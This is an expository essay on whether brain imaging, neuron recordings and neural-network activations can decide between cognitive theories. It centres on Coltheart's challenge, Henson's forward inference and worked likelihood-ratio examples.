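# Whether recordings of internal activity can decide between theories of cognitive processes

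## Theories, recordings and what counts as evidence

When people recognise a word from a list they studied earlier, they sometimes remember reading it and sometimes only know that it was on the list. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether remembering and knowing are two memory processes or one process at different strengths.

The disagreement is one case of a general difficulty in studying the mind: theories that describe quite different processes can predict the same behaviour. Researchers can also look for evidence in internal activity. Brain scanners and electrodes pick up some of what happens between a question and an answer, and in an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can read every intermediate number. They disagree about how much this helps. In the best-known exchange, Coltheart (2006) argued in *What has functional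 neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?* that no brain-imaging study to date had distinguished between two competing psychological theories. Richard Henson, a neuroscientist who had put forward several studies as examples, disagreed.

### Why behaviour can leave the question open

In a typical memory experiment, participants study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. When they judge a word to be old, they answer "Remember" if they recall some detail of studying it, such as what came just before it, and "Know" if it is only familiar. According to dual-process theories, the two answers draw in different proportions on recollection, which retrieves details, and familiarity, which does not. Single-process theories have only one quantity, memory strength, which varies from word to word and is higher on average for words that were on the list. In these theories,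 participants set two cut-offs for memory strength and answer "Remember" above the higher one, "Know" between the two, and "new" below both.

Behaviour alone may not separate these theories. For example, longer study might raise the rate of Remember answers without changing the rate of Know answers. Two processes could produce this result if only one of them responds to study time, but so could a single scale. For illustration, suppose the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.5, and the strengths of the studied words follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With an average strength of 0.5, participants answer Remember to 16% of the studied words and Know to 34%. If longer study raises the average to 1.5, Remember answers rise to 50% and Know answers stay at 34%, because as many words enter the band between the cut-offs from below as leave it at the top.

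Because of moves like these, the behavioural data seemed inconclusive to Henson (2006) in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*. Kwon, Rugg and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, still described the two views as hard to separate by behaviour alone. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, caution that a Remember answer reports an experience, and that the process that produces the experience may differ from the one that identified the word as old. So even a clean split between the two kinds of answer would not directly establish a split between two kinds of retrieval.

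### What a cognitive theory claims

A cognitive theory explains behaviour in terms of the information a system holds and the operations it performs on that information. It does not specify what the system is made of or where in it each operation happens.

The usual way to draw this line comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed three levels for describing anything that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to both minds and language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items are rung up in, and such expectations identify the problem as arithmetic. The algorithmic level concerns the form in which the system holds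 its information and the steps it takes. One register might add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, and another might convert the prices to binary first. The implementation level concerns the physical parts, which could be gears in an old register and transistors in a new one. The levels constrain each other only loosely. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementation level with sorting, which could be done by Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, or a person with a stack of index cards.

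Cognitive theories belong to the algorithmic level. Both sides of the memory dispute agree that the problem is to tell studied words from new ones, but they disagree about what information people use to solve it. Many dual-process theorists also hold that recollection depends on circuits around the hippocampus and familiarity on circuits around the perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring region. This is a further claim about location, and someone could reject it and remain a dual-process theorist. *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006) relies on the same distinction when it argues that learning where the brain performs a process would probably reveal little about how it performs it.

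Ku and colleagues place brain scans, single-neuron recordings and most studies of network internals at the implementation level. The theories concern a different level, so using this evidence to support them requires an inference from one level to the other. For example, someone who opens a cash register and finds wheels with ten positions each has good reason to think that it adds in decimal. The wheels don't prove this, since an engineer could use them for some other scheme, and they count as evidence only to someone who already has an idea of how wheels and number systems tend to correspond.

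### What recordings measure

Here, a recording is any measurement of activity inside a system while it performs a task. The three main kinds differ greatly in what they capture.

Most published pictures of the brain at work come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in the blood's oxygen content that follow indirectly from neurons firing, rather than the firing itself. Active neurons use more oxygen, but nearby vessels widen and the extra flow usually brings in more oxygen than the neurons consume, leaving more oxygen-rich blood in the tissue. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured these steps separately in 40 people. Where the fMRI signal rose during mental arithmetic, blood flow increased by about 6.5% and oxygen use by about 3.1%, while the signal changed by 0.37%.

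The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one value for each. In most studies a voxel is several millimetres across and can contain about a million cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* Specialised studies of the layers of the cortex use voxels of about 0.8 to 1 millimetre. The response is also slow, peaking about four to five seconds after the neural event, according to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. Two processes that run half a second apart, or in intermingled groups of cells, can therefore easily look like one. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp, tracks changes by the millisecond but locates them poorly.

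A more awkward problem, which finer voxels do not solve, is how to interpret a change in the signal. Researchers usually read a stronger signal as more neural activity and a weaker one as less. Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction. In *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026) recorded fMRI and individual neurons simultaneously in resting macaques, sampling about a cubic millimetre of tissue, roughly one voxel, in each animal. Of 157 neurons, 46.5% tended to fire more when the local signal rose and 29.9% tended to fire less. The proportions could well differ during a task. Still, "this region was more active" summarises many cells doing different things, and some of the added activity may be inhibition.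 In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2012) traces limits of this sort to the organisation of the brain and doubts that better scanners will remove them.

Single-neuron recording measures neural activity directly rather than through its effects on the blood. An electrode in the tissue picks up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of cells right next to its tip. The timing is very precise. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* sampled the signal 30,000 times a second. Its 21 participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical monitoring. Most single-neuron data from humans come from such patients, and other single-neuron data come from animals.

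This method records only a small fraction of the brain's neurons at a time. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest efforts so far, which involved 12 laboratories, 139 mice and 699 probe insertions. It produced 621,733 candidate units, of which 75,708 passed the checks for being a single, well-isolated neuron. That averages 108 per insertion, and most sessions used two probes at a time, so an experimenter typically recorded a couple of hundred such neurons at once in a brain that has tens of millions.

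An artificial neural network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight fixed by training, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, for a given input to the network, is the unit's activation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) presents a toy network in which one unit subtracts the second input from the first and outputs the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. Its activation is 2 for inputs 3 and 1, and 0 for inputs 1 and 3.

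An experimenter can read that 2 without noise or delay. They can also overwrite it with a 0, leave everything else alone, and run the rest of the network to see whether the output changes. Causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network runs a given algorithm, compares the effects of such changes with the effects of matching changes in the algorithm. Neuroscience has nothing close to this level of access and control. Outsiders don't have it for many of the leading commercial models either, because the owners keep the weights private, but for any network that researchers can run themselves, the only limit is computing power.

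Geiger and colleagues open their paper by imagining neuroscience with the same freedom to observe and intervene, and they note that many authors have argued a good explanation of thought would still be a long way off. A complete list of activations describes a system at the implementation level, but it doesn't specify which numbers represent what.

### Likelihood ratios, and three senses of "decide"

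A result is evidence for one theory over another to the extent that it is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the result if the first theory is true by its probability if the second is true.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an experiment has a 60% chance of producing a certain pattern of brain activity if remembering and knowing are two processes, and a 20% chance if they are one. Observing the pattern then gives a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of two processes. Someone who started with even odds should move to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Someone who started at 4 to 1 against should move to 4 to 3 against, about 43%, and can reasonably go on preferring the single-process theory. Failing to observe the pattern favours the single-process theory, because the likelihood ratio is then 40% to 80%, or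 one half. If the pattern had a 90% chance of appearing on either theory, the ratio would be 1, and observing it should change nobody's mind, however well it fits the experimenter's preferred theory.

Neither memory theory yields such percentages by itself. A claim about recollection and familiarity implies nothing about blood oxygen without a further claim connecting mental processes with brain tissue, for instance that different processes tend to use different regions. Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, argues that brain imaging cannot bear on psychological theories without some addition of this kind, and Henson (2006), in his reply to Coltheart, calls such additions bridging assumptions. Doubt about a bridging assumption weakens the evidence but need not make it worthless. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is false,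 the pattern has a 40% chance of appearing under either theory. The two probabilities then become 50% and 30%, and their ratio drops from 3 to about 1.7.

Using recordings to decide between theories might mean refuting one of them, by finding a result that could not occur if it were true. A single psychology experiment almost never does this, partly because a defender can always blame the bridging assumption instead. Deciding might also mean favouring one theory over another, which takes only a likelihood ratio other than 1. Or it might mean settling the question, so that the accumulated evidence leaves informed people with no good reason to go on defending the rival. A string of favourable ratios may not be enough to settle it, because a ratio compares only the theories someone has thought to compare, and a third theory may account for the same results just as well.

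Henson thinks much of his disagreement with Coltheart arose because they meant different things by "distinguish". In his view, no single experiment refutes a psychological theory. He sees theories as competing more like species, with those that gather the most support tending to survive. But Roskies reads Coltheart as asking only for data that favour one theory over the other, not for a refutation. That is the fairest standard for a single study.

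Whether recordings can in principle favour one cognitive theory over another is a separate question from whether any have done so. The first question arises because the theories concern information and operations, while the recordings measure blood flow, spikes or activations. One sound example would answer yes to both. Repeated failures would leave the first question open, because the instruments might be too imprecise or the theories too vague to predict anything about a system's internal activity. In brains, it is hard to tell which explains a failure. In an artificial network, activations can be measured exactly, so if recordings still can't separate two accounts of how it performs a task, the cause must be something other than imprecise measurement.

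## Coltheart's challenge to brain imaging

Max Coltheart, a cognitive psychologist at Macquarie University in Australia, made separate claims about what brain imaging could ever do and what it had done so far.

He set out the first, which he called the ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological position, in *Brain Imaging, Connectionism, and Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2004). On this view, facts about the brain do not constrain what a mental information-processing system can be like, so no observation of brain activity could confirm or refute a model of such a system. He compared this to a computer, where knowing everything about the hardware would reveal nothing serious about the software. Asked whether cognitive neuropsychology should contain any "neuro" at all, someone who holds the position answers, "Certainly not; what would be the point?" Coltheart labelled the position extreme, but Roskies,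 who quotes the passage, takes it to be Coltheart's own view.

The second claim, from 2006, is that no imaging study to date had distinguished between two competing psychological theories. It is much weaker, since a single good study would refute it, and Coltheart accepted that a future study might. Some critics thought the two claims were closer than he admitted. *How Images of the Brain can Constrain Cognitive Theory* (2006) calls the restriction to past work mainly rhetorical, because Coltheart added that if so much research contained no example, the question of whether imaging could distinguish between such theories even in principle would deserve far more attention.

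The computer analogy is weaker than it looks. An imaging study records activity while the system is working, so it is more like a log of a running program than a list of a laptop's parts. The list would reveal little about the laptop's software, because the same parts can run almost any program, but the log would be informative. If we knew how the machine stores lists, a log of which memory locations a sorting program read, and in what order, could show us whether it keeps swapping neighbours or splits the list in half and merges the pieces. Roskies also thinks Coltheart is wrong about computers.

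### The terms, and two disputes about reading

To meet Coltheart's challenge, a challenger must first name two theories "expressed solely at the psychological level", with no mention of the brain, that psychologists have taken seriously. One theory must predict some pattern of imaging data, X, and the other must predict that X will not occur. Finally, a study must have found that X was present or absent. Showing where a process takes place in the brain does not meet the challenge.

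To show that other kinds of data could decide between cognitive theories, Coltheart described two disputes about reading aloud that he thought evidence from behaviour and from brain-damaged patients had already settled.

The first dispute is about how readers turn print into speech. According to the parallel theory, they convert all the letters of a word at once, while according to the serial theory, part of the conversion runs from left to right. Coltheart cited three findings for the serial theory. The time people take to read an irregularly spelled word aloud depends on where the irregularity falls, for example at the start of "chef" or in the middle of "pint". People name the ink colour of a made-up word faster if the word shares a sound with the colour name, and the benefit depends on the sound's position in the made-up word. A word flashed too briefly to notice speeds up the reading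 of the next word if the two share a sound, most of all if it is the first sound. All three effects would be expected if readers worked through the letters in order.

Henson (2006) did not think these findings settled much. Zorzi (2000) had reproduced the irregular-word result with a simulated network that converts all the letters at once. There, the effect depended on how consistently a spelling maps onto a sound, which tends to correlate with position in real words (Roberts and colleagues disputed this in 2003). Kinoshita and Woollams (2002) had attributed the result with flashed words to the preparation of speech. People have to pronounce sounds in order however they worked them out, so a similar effect should appear when they name pictures, which contain no letters. Henson suspected that the ink-colour result had the same cause. But he did not defend the parallel theory. He listed further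 evidence that Coltheart had pointed out to him, and he knew of no data that contradicted the serial theory. So on his account the serial theory is still ahead, but by less than Coltheart believed.

The second dispute is about whether readers need to access the meaning of uncommon irregular words, such as "yacht", to pronounce them. Coltheart thought they don't, and cited four single-case studies of patients who had impaired knowledge of meanings but read irregular words normally. Roe (2008) explains in *What can neuroimaging tell us about the mind?* that if reading these words requires accessing their meaning, every patient with such an impairment should have trouble with them, so even one who reads them normally is strong evidence against the theory.

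Henson answered with a larger group, 48 patients his colleagues in Cambridge had studied. They had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually erodes knowledge of what words and things mean. Patients who had lost more of this knowledge had more trouble reading irregular words, and the correlation was highly reliable. Plaut and colleagues (1996) had built a model of reading that predicts this. Three of the patients, much like Coltheart's four cases, at first read irregular words normally despite a detectable loss of meaning, but their reading of these words became abnormal as the loss deepened. Henson concluded that the patient data favour the theory that meaning is needed, the opposite of what Coltheart had said.

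Neither group of patients seems decisive. Coltheart's four cases refute the claim that any loss of meaning impairs the reading of irregular words. They don't refute the milder claim that meaning helps, and that a patient with a moderate loss still has enough left to read these words. Henson's correlation fits the milder claim, but it could also arise if the disease spread from tissue that stores meanings into separate tissue that stores pronunciations. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about how disease damages a mind. Henson mentions one such assumption, which neuropsychologists call transparency. It is roughly the assumption that a damaged mind works like a normal one with a component impaired, and not like a reorganised one. So the patient data that Coltheart presented as a model also depend on a bridging assumption.

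### Words in plain view

Coltheart then examined five brain imaging cases and found fault with each. One was Henson's study of Remember and Know answers. *Can Cognitive Neuroscience Tell Us Anything About the Mind?* (Dean, 2007) summarises another, which was about how people predict what someone else will do next. They might run a rough simulation of the other person's mental state, or they might apply a theory about that person. Ramnani and Miall (2004) expected activity in one part of the brain if the simulation account was right and in another if the theory account was. The results were much messier, and Coltheart argued that they gave neither account substantial support.

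A third case came much closer to what Coltheart had asked for. People who concentrate on one thing often fail to report another in plain view. In the best-known demonstration, viewers of a ball game fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Mack and Rock (1998) called this inattentional blindness and held that there is no perception without attention. Wolfe (1999) suggested inattentional amnesia instead: people perceive the unattended thing and instantly forget it. Asking viewers afterwards can't decide between the two theories, because on both they will answer that they saw nothing.

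In *Inattentional blindness vs. inattentional amnesia for fixated but ignored words*, Rees and colleagues (1999) used fMRI to look for signs of reading at the moment the words appeared. Participants watched a rapid stream of drawings with letters printed over them, which formed either words or rows of consonants such as NSFHT. When participants attended to the letters, regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes responded differently to words and consonants. When they attended to the drawings, the difference disappeared, although they were still looking directly at the letters. If people read ignored words and then forget them, the difference should have remained, so its absence favoured blindness over amnesia.

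Both theories are about mental processes, and they predict opposite scan results. Coltheart objected on other grounds. His first objection drew on picture-word interference, in which people take longer to name a picture when a word related in meaning is printed over it, even though the word is irrelevant to the task. They evidently process that word, so the blindness theory has to explain why people would be blind to the words in the experiment by Rees and colleagues. Perhaps naming pictures is easier and leaves some attention to spare, but then the theory has to specify how much attention is too little. Coltheart also argued that, to show that inattention abolishes word recognition, the researchers would have needed evidence from the visual word form area. This patch of the left fusiform gyrus responds to strings of letters, including made-up words with plausible spellings.

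The case for blindness also depends on finding no difference, and so on how sensitive the scanner is. Suppose the chance of finding no difference is 95% if people are blind to the ignored words. If they do read the words and the scanner would detect this 80% of the time, the chance of finding no difference is only 20%, and the likelihood ratio is almost 5 in favour of blindness. If the scanner would detect it only 30% of the time, the chance of finding no difference is 70%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. Rees and colleagues did find a difference for attended words, so the scanner could detect reading in some conditions, but ignored words might well produce a fainter signal.

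Later evidence suggests that the brain does respond differently to ignored words and ignored consonants. *Inattentional Amnesia to Words in a High Attentional Load Task* repeated the task while recording event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a stimulus measured at the scalp, and found differences at several places. The paper suggests that fMRI and electrical recordings may be sensitive to different kinds of neural activity.

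This weakens the case for blindness, but it doesn't establish amnesia. A brain can distinguish words from consonants without the person being aware of the words, and a supporter of Mack and Rock could say that only awareness needs attention. There is also behavioural evidence against amnesia. In *Differential Processing for Actively Ignored Pictures and Words*, participants later recognised ignored words at better than chance, with an average score of 0.68. They could not have done this if they had instantly forgotten every ignored word, or had never processed any. The original theories were probably too simple, and "perceive" was too vague a word to test with a scan.

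### Theories about the mind or about the brain

The journal *Cortex* published Coltheart's 2006 paper with replies from several researchers and a rejoinder, *Perhaps Functional Neuroimaging Has Not Told Us Anything about the Mind (So Far)*. In two of the exchanges, Coltheart argued that the theories under discussion were not psychological theories, or that they predicted nothing about the brain.

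Carlo Umiltà's example was visual attention. People can direct their attention at will (endogenous attention), or something such as a sudden flash can capture it (exogenous attention). One cognitive system might govern both, or each might have its own. Imaging had shown that endogenous attention activates an upper network of parietal and frontal regions, while exogenous attention activates a lower one. Umiltà took this as evidence for two systems.

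Coltheart replied that Umiltà had not said how the one system or the two systems would work. He also argued that "cognitive system" could be replaced with "brain system" in both theories without changing anything else in Umiltà's paper, and concluded that they were theories about the brain. Roskies rejects this argument because replacing a word can change what a sentence is about, so the replacement doesn't show what the original sentence was about. That seems right, and Umiltà's theories do differ about the mind, since only the single-system theory suggests shared components. But Coltheart had a point about their vagueness. When Roskies restates the theories, she can say only that the two kinds of attention are functionally similar or functionally diverse, and she concedes that this puts few constraints on how either works.

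John Jonides and his co-authors offered an example from working memory, the short-term store that people use when reasoning or following a conversation. According to Smith and Jonides (1997), researchers had studied it almost entirely through behaviour until the 1990s. Smith and Jonides reported imaging work that found that holding verbal information in mind engages different brain regions from holding spatial information. Jonides and his co-authors counted this as support for the theory that people have separate working-memory systems for the two.

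In his rejoinder, Coltheart argued that finding the same regions at work in both cases would not have contradicted the theory of separate systems, since nothing in the theory requires separate cognitive systems to occupy separate tissue. He concluded that no result could support the theory, because every possible result was compatible with it. He granted that the scans decided between a theory of two brain systems and a theory of one, but held that those were theories about the brain and therefore irrelevant. He also said that nobody had advocated a single cognitive system for both kinds of information.

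### What the challenge has to allow

Roskies noticed that these replies would work against any example. By Coltheart's rules, a psychological theory contains only terms for mental functions, inputs and outputs, so whatever follows from the theory alone must be in the same terms. A pattern of imaging data is a set of locations in the brain, and no location is a mental function. So no purely psychological theory can predict such a pattern, and no study could meet the challenge as Coltheart stated it.

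The philosopher Martin Davies raises a related problem. He reconstructs Coltheart's reasoning as an argument that cognitive theories contain nothing about the brain, so they make no predictions about it, so findings about it cannot count for or against them. But if cognitive theories describe only representations and algorithms, they contain nothing about behaviour either, and by the same reasoning reaction times could not count for or against them. The serial theory of reading, for example, implies nothing about how long anyone takes to read "chef" without assumptions about how long each step takes and what happens when two pronunciations conflict.

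Still, psychologists have had much more practice linking their theories to behaviour than to brain activity. *Cognitive theory development as we know it* argues that existing cognitive models of reading predict response times and accuracy but have no way to model a brain signal, so researchers should not judge them by brain data. This is a reason to trust the link to brain activity less than the link to behaviour, but researchers could add a way to model brain signals.

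Roskies didn't think Coltheart had meant to set a task that was impossible by definition, since he would then have had no reason to go through the examples one by one. He also said he fully accepted "some systematic mapping from psychological function to brain structure". She therefore proposed a revised challenge in which the theories must still be purely psychological, but a challenger may add bridging assumptions, for instance that a certain function goes with activity in a certain region.

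An assumption of this kind can also be general. For the *Cortex* examples, Roskies assumes that activity in the same structures is evidence of the same function, and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. This tends to hold, but there are exceptions. Given this assumption, separate networks for the two kinds of attention are some evidence for two cognitive systems, and Roskies concludes that Umiltà's example meets the revised challenge. The working memory result likewise favours separate systems over a single one, but she accepts that Coltheart can still dismiss that example if nobody held the single-system theory.

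Even under the revised rules, an example can fail because its particular assumption is wrong. Roe describes such a case, about reading numerals aloud. When people see "7" and say "seven", they might always go through the meaning of the number, never do so, or do so only sometimes. Coltheart accepted all three as rival psychological theories. The assumption was that the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, becomes active when people process meaning. Scans showed it active whenever people read numerals aloud, which would support the first theory if the assumption were right. But the region is also active during tasks that don't require the meaning of numbers, so the constant activity might have had some other cause. Coltheart concluded that it was compatible with all three theories.

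Theories that are compatible with the same activity need not be equally probable. If the region is active more often when people process number meanings than when they don't, its activity favours the first theory a little. Roe suggests a better test, which is to find out whether people with damage to the region can still process the meaning of numbers.

### The consistency fallacy

By 2013 Coltheart had adopted much of this framework. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (Coltheart, 2013) divides imaging studies of cognition into two kinds. Some try to find where in the brain a cognitive system operates. Researchers have to define that system before they can look for it, so here cognitive theory informs imaging and not the other way round. Other studies test cognitive theories, and for these Coltheart now says that researchers must add to the theory explicit proposals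 about how cognition relates to the brain. Whether imaging can inform the theory then depends on how plausible those proposals are. This position is close to Roskies's revised challenge, and Coltheart no longer bans any mention of the brain.

Coltheart's remaining objection is a general form of his earlier complaint about working memory. Researchers commit the consistency fallacy when they say a result supports a theory because it fits the theory's predictions, without showing that some other possible result would have contradicted those predictions.

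Coltheart had some evidence that the fallacy was common. *Using functional neuroimaging to test theories of cognition* (Tressoldi, Sella, Coltheart and Umiltà, 2012) surveyed imaging studies from 2007 to 2011. *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* (Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher, 2013) reports that, of the studies in eight journals, 89% aimed to locate cognitive processes and 11% aimed to test a theory of cognition. About half of those testing a theory committed the fallacy, so only around one study in twenty tested a theory and avoided it.

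Mather and colleagues reply that, to their knowledge, nobody has made the same check on behavioural studies, which may do no better. They cite Greenwald (2012), who reviewed 13 prominent controversies in cognitive and social psychology and found that only one had been clearly resolved, by brain imaging. They also reject Coltheart's view that imaging can inform a theory only if a process takes place in only one region and that region does nothing else.

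The fallacy is easy to fall into when a theory is loose. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* finds that almost any pattern of activity can fit the dual-process theory of moral judgment. In this theory, emotion pushes people away from utilitarian choices, such as harming one person to save several, while deliberate reasoning pushes people towards them. In one study, activity in areas associated with emotion went with more utilitarian choices, apparently the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers replied that the result did not necessarily undermine their theory and only challenged an overly simple version of it. *Developing developmental cognitive neuroscience* describes the same problem developing more slowly in research on adolescents' sensitivity to reward. Studies use different tasks, age groups and analyses and find effects in different regions, but they can still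 seem to confirm one another because each fits some part of the same broad model.

However, Coltheart's rule is too strict if it means that only results a theory predicted can support it. Chatham (2013) points out in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment* that evidence supports or undermines a theory relative to its rivals. Even if a theory does not predict one result over another, the result can raise or lower its standing against a rival that does.

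The working-memory example can illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose that under the theory of separate systems, verbal and spatial tasks are equally likely to engage different regions or the same ones. Under the single-system theory, combined with a bridging assumption, there is an 80% chance that they engage the same regions and a 20% chance that they engage different ones. Suppose also that the two theories start out equally probable. If the scans show different regions, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 20, or 2.5, and the probability of separate systems rises from 50% to 71%. If they show the same regions, the ratio is 50 to 80, and the probability falls to 38%. Either result changes the probability of the separate-systems theory, even though that theory favors neither, because the single-system theory favors one.

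If both theories gave each result a 50% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and no result would favor either theory. Chatham agrees that no evidence is possible in that situation, but suggests that the cause is more often underdeveloped theories than bad inference.

So Coltheart was wrong to infer that a result cannot support a theory if every possible result is compatible with it. A weaker form of his rule still holds: if one result would raise a theory's probability, another possible result must lower it, as finding the same regions would have done here. Researchers still have no evidence for their theory if they would have counted any outcome as support and name no rival theory that would have predicted the results better or worse.

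A theory to which the data are irrelevant implies no probabilities for them, but Chatham treats it as giving every outcome the same probability. Those probabilities then depend on how researchers list the outcomes. Suppose they distinguish ten degrees of overlap between the verbal and spatial regions and count only complete separation as "different regions". The theory of separate systems now gives that result a 10% chance. If the rival still gives it 20%, finding different regions lowers the probability of separate systems from 50% to 33%, so the same result counts against the theory it supported before. To avoid this, someone has to state how separate cognitive systems would probably show up in the brain, which is the embellishment that Coltheart asks for.

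The arithmetic also does not answer Coltheart's complaint that nobody believed in a single system. If psychologists were already 98% sure that verbal and spatial working memory were separate, then with the original figures the scans would raise that to about 99.2%.

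## Henson's forward inference from patterns of brain activity

Henson's answer to Coltheart depends on one form of argument, which specifies in advance how a difference between mental processes should show up in the brain. Suppose one theory says that two experimental conditions differ in whether they engage some cognitive process, and a rival theory says they do not. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, Henson counts this as evidence for the first theory. He called this argument function-to-structure deduction in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) and renamed it forward inference in 2006.

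The word "qualitatively" matters because both theories usually predict some difference in brain activity. For example, under the single-process theory of recognition memory, a region that responds to memory strength should be more active for Remember answers than for Know answers. Henson complained that Coltheart had overlooked this when he described the single-process theory as predicting identical activity. The theory rules out only differences that more or less of one process could not produce.

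A researcher can make a forward inference without knowing what any part of the brain does, because the evidence is the difference between the two patterns, no matter which regions differ or how many. Reverse inference, from activity in a region to a particular process, requires knowing what that region does. Henson's only assumption about how processes map onto the brain is that the same process does not use different regions in different conditions of one experiment (weak systematicity). Still, Henson thinks a forward inference is more valuable if the regions fit other evidence, for example if damage to them impairs the same task.

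If people can tell two conditions apart, their brains must differ in some way between them, but Henson argues that the difference need not be qualitative, so forward inference would not always find a second process. He adds that a good experiment holds everything constant except the process in dispute. For example, if participants responded with one finger for Remember and another for Know, experimenters would swap the fingers for half of them. In *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, Henson (2011) answers someone who had asked whether different activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would show that the brain has a module for each cuisine. He says it might show two processes of some kind, but further experiments would have to test whether they concerned cuisine or something else, such as the colours in the pictures.

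### What counts as a qualitative difference

Suppose a researcher measures two regions while participants answer New, Know or Remember, and uses correct New answers as the baseline. The table gives five invented sets of results. The interaction is the Remember value minus the Know value in region 1, minus the same difference in region 2.

| Pattern | Region 1 (New, Know, Remember) | Region 2 (New, Know, Remember) | Interaction | How one process could produce it |
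|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven noise | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | It affects both regions equally |
| Opposite responses | 0, 1, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | It excites region 1 and suppresses region 2 |
| Idle region | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | It does not affect region 2 |
| Unequal blood flow | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | Blood flow responds twice as strongly in region 1 |
| Crossover | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 2 | It could not |

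Brain maps usually show only the voxels where a difference is statistically significant. In the uneven-noise pattern, the two regions respond identically but region 2's measurements are less reliable, so a map of Remember minus Know might show region 1 alone. It would then look as if the two answers used different tissue. Henson's first criterion prevents this mistake by requiring a significant interaction between region and condition, which means that the difference between Remember and Know must vary between the regions. Here the difference is 1 in both regions, so there is no interaction.

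Besides an interaction, Henson requires that the two regions respond in the same direction, relative to the baseline, in at least one of the conditions. This second criterion excludes two kinds of misleading interaction. If two regions inhibit each other, a single process can produce an interaction by raising activity in one and lowering it in the other. An interaction can also arise because one of the "regions" is a ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity with no neurons.

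The unequal-blood-flow pattern passes both tests, but the neurons in the two regions could be behaving identically, because the same neural activity can change blood oxygen more in one region than in another. So for fMRI Henson adds a third criterion, that the responses cross over, with region 1 responding more to Remember than to Know and region 2 responding more to Know than to Remember. A stronger blood response in one region can't produce this crossover, because it can enlarge the difference between Remember and Know but not reverse it.

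The crossover pattern meets all three criteria. Activity rises in both regions from New to Know, but from Know to Remember it rises in region 1 and falls in region 2. A single process could not produce this pattern if activity in each region only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the process increases. In region 1, activity for Know lies between activity for New and Remember, so the amount of the process in the Know condition must also lie between the other two. Know should then be in the middle in region 2 as well, but it has the highest activity. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) had described the same pattern in behavioural data and called it a reversed association.

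In 2011 Henson set out the logic formally. H1 is the hypothesis that there is only one process, and H2 is the hypothesis that every measurement is monotonic, meaning that it moves in only one direction as the output of the process increases. Together they rule out a reversed association, so if researchers find one and H2 is true, H1 must be false. Because real measurements are noisy, Henson treats such a result as strong evidence against a single process, not disproof.

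The argument needs at least two measurements, which is why Henson thinks brain data can reveal more than behavioural data. A response time is one measurement, and a single process can produce many patterns in it. Pinel and colleagues (2001) asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. Response times depended on how far apart the two numbers were and on whether the number appeared as a numeral or a word, and the two effects added together. Henson shows that a single process responding to the sum of distance and notation would give the same times, so they don't establish that separate processes handle the two. In the brain scans, one region responded to notation but not distance, and another to distance but not notation. No single process could produce this result if the measurements are monotonic, provided the missing effects were absent rather than too small to detect.

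Few studies meet the full standard. In 2011 Henson could point to only one clear reversed association in independently defined regions, reported by Weber and Huettel (2008). Independent definition matters because a scan covers so many voxels that some will show an effect by chance. With 50,000 voxels and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 voxels would appear more active for Remember than for Know by chance, and another 50 would appear to show the opposite. A researcher who picked one voxel from each group would find a crossover produced by chance. Henson acknowledges that the choice of regions was an issue for his own examples.

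### Remembering and knowing in the scanner

Henson's main example was an earlier study he had helped to run. In *Recollection and familiarity in recognition memory* (1999), Henson, Rugg and colleagues scanned 12 volunteers (Henson's later summary gives 11). According to *interpretazione dati fMRI*, a set of Italian lecture slides about Coltheart's paper, the volunteers first decided whether each of 90 letter strings was a word. Later they saw the 60 real words again, along with 30 new ones, and answered Remember, Know or New.

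The posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back, was more active for Remember than for Know, while part of the right lateral frontal cortex showed the opposite pattern. The original paper did not report a test of the interaction, but Henson later said that it was significant and that both regions had responded above the baseline. He concluded that the difference was qualitative, assuming that blood flow follows neural activity in the same way in both regions. His strictest criterion is meant to make that assumption unnecessary, so the example does not quite meet it.

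The frontal result was hard to reconcile with the single-process theory even on its own. The theory places Know words between Remember and New words in memory strength, but the region responded more to Know words than to either of the others, so its activity could not simply rise or fall with memory strength.

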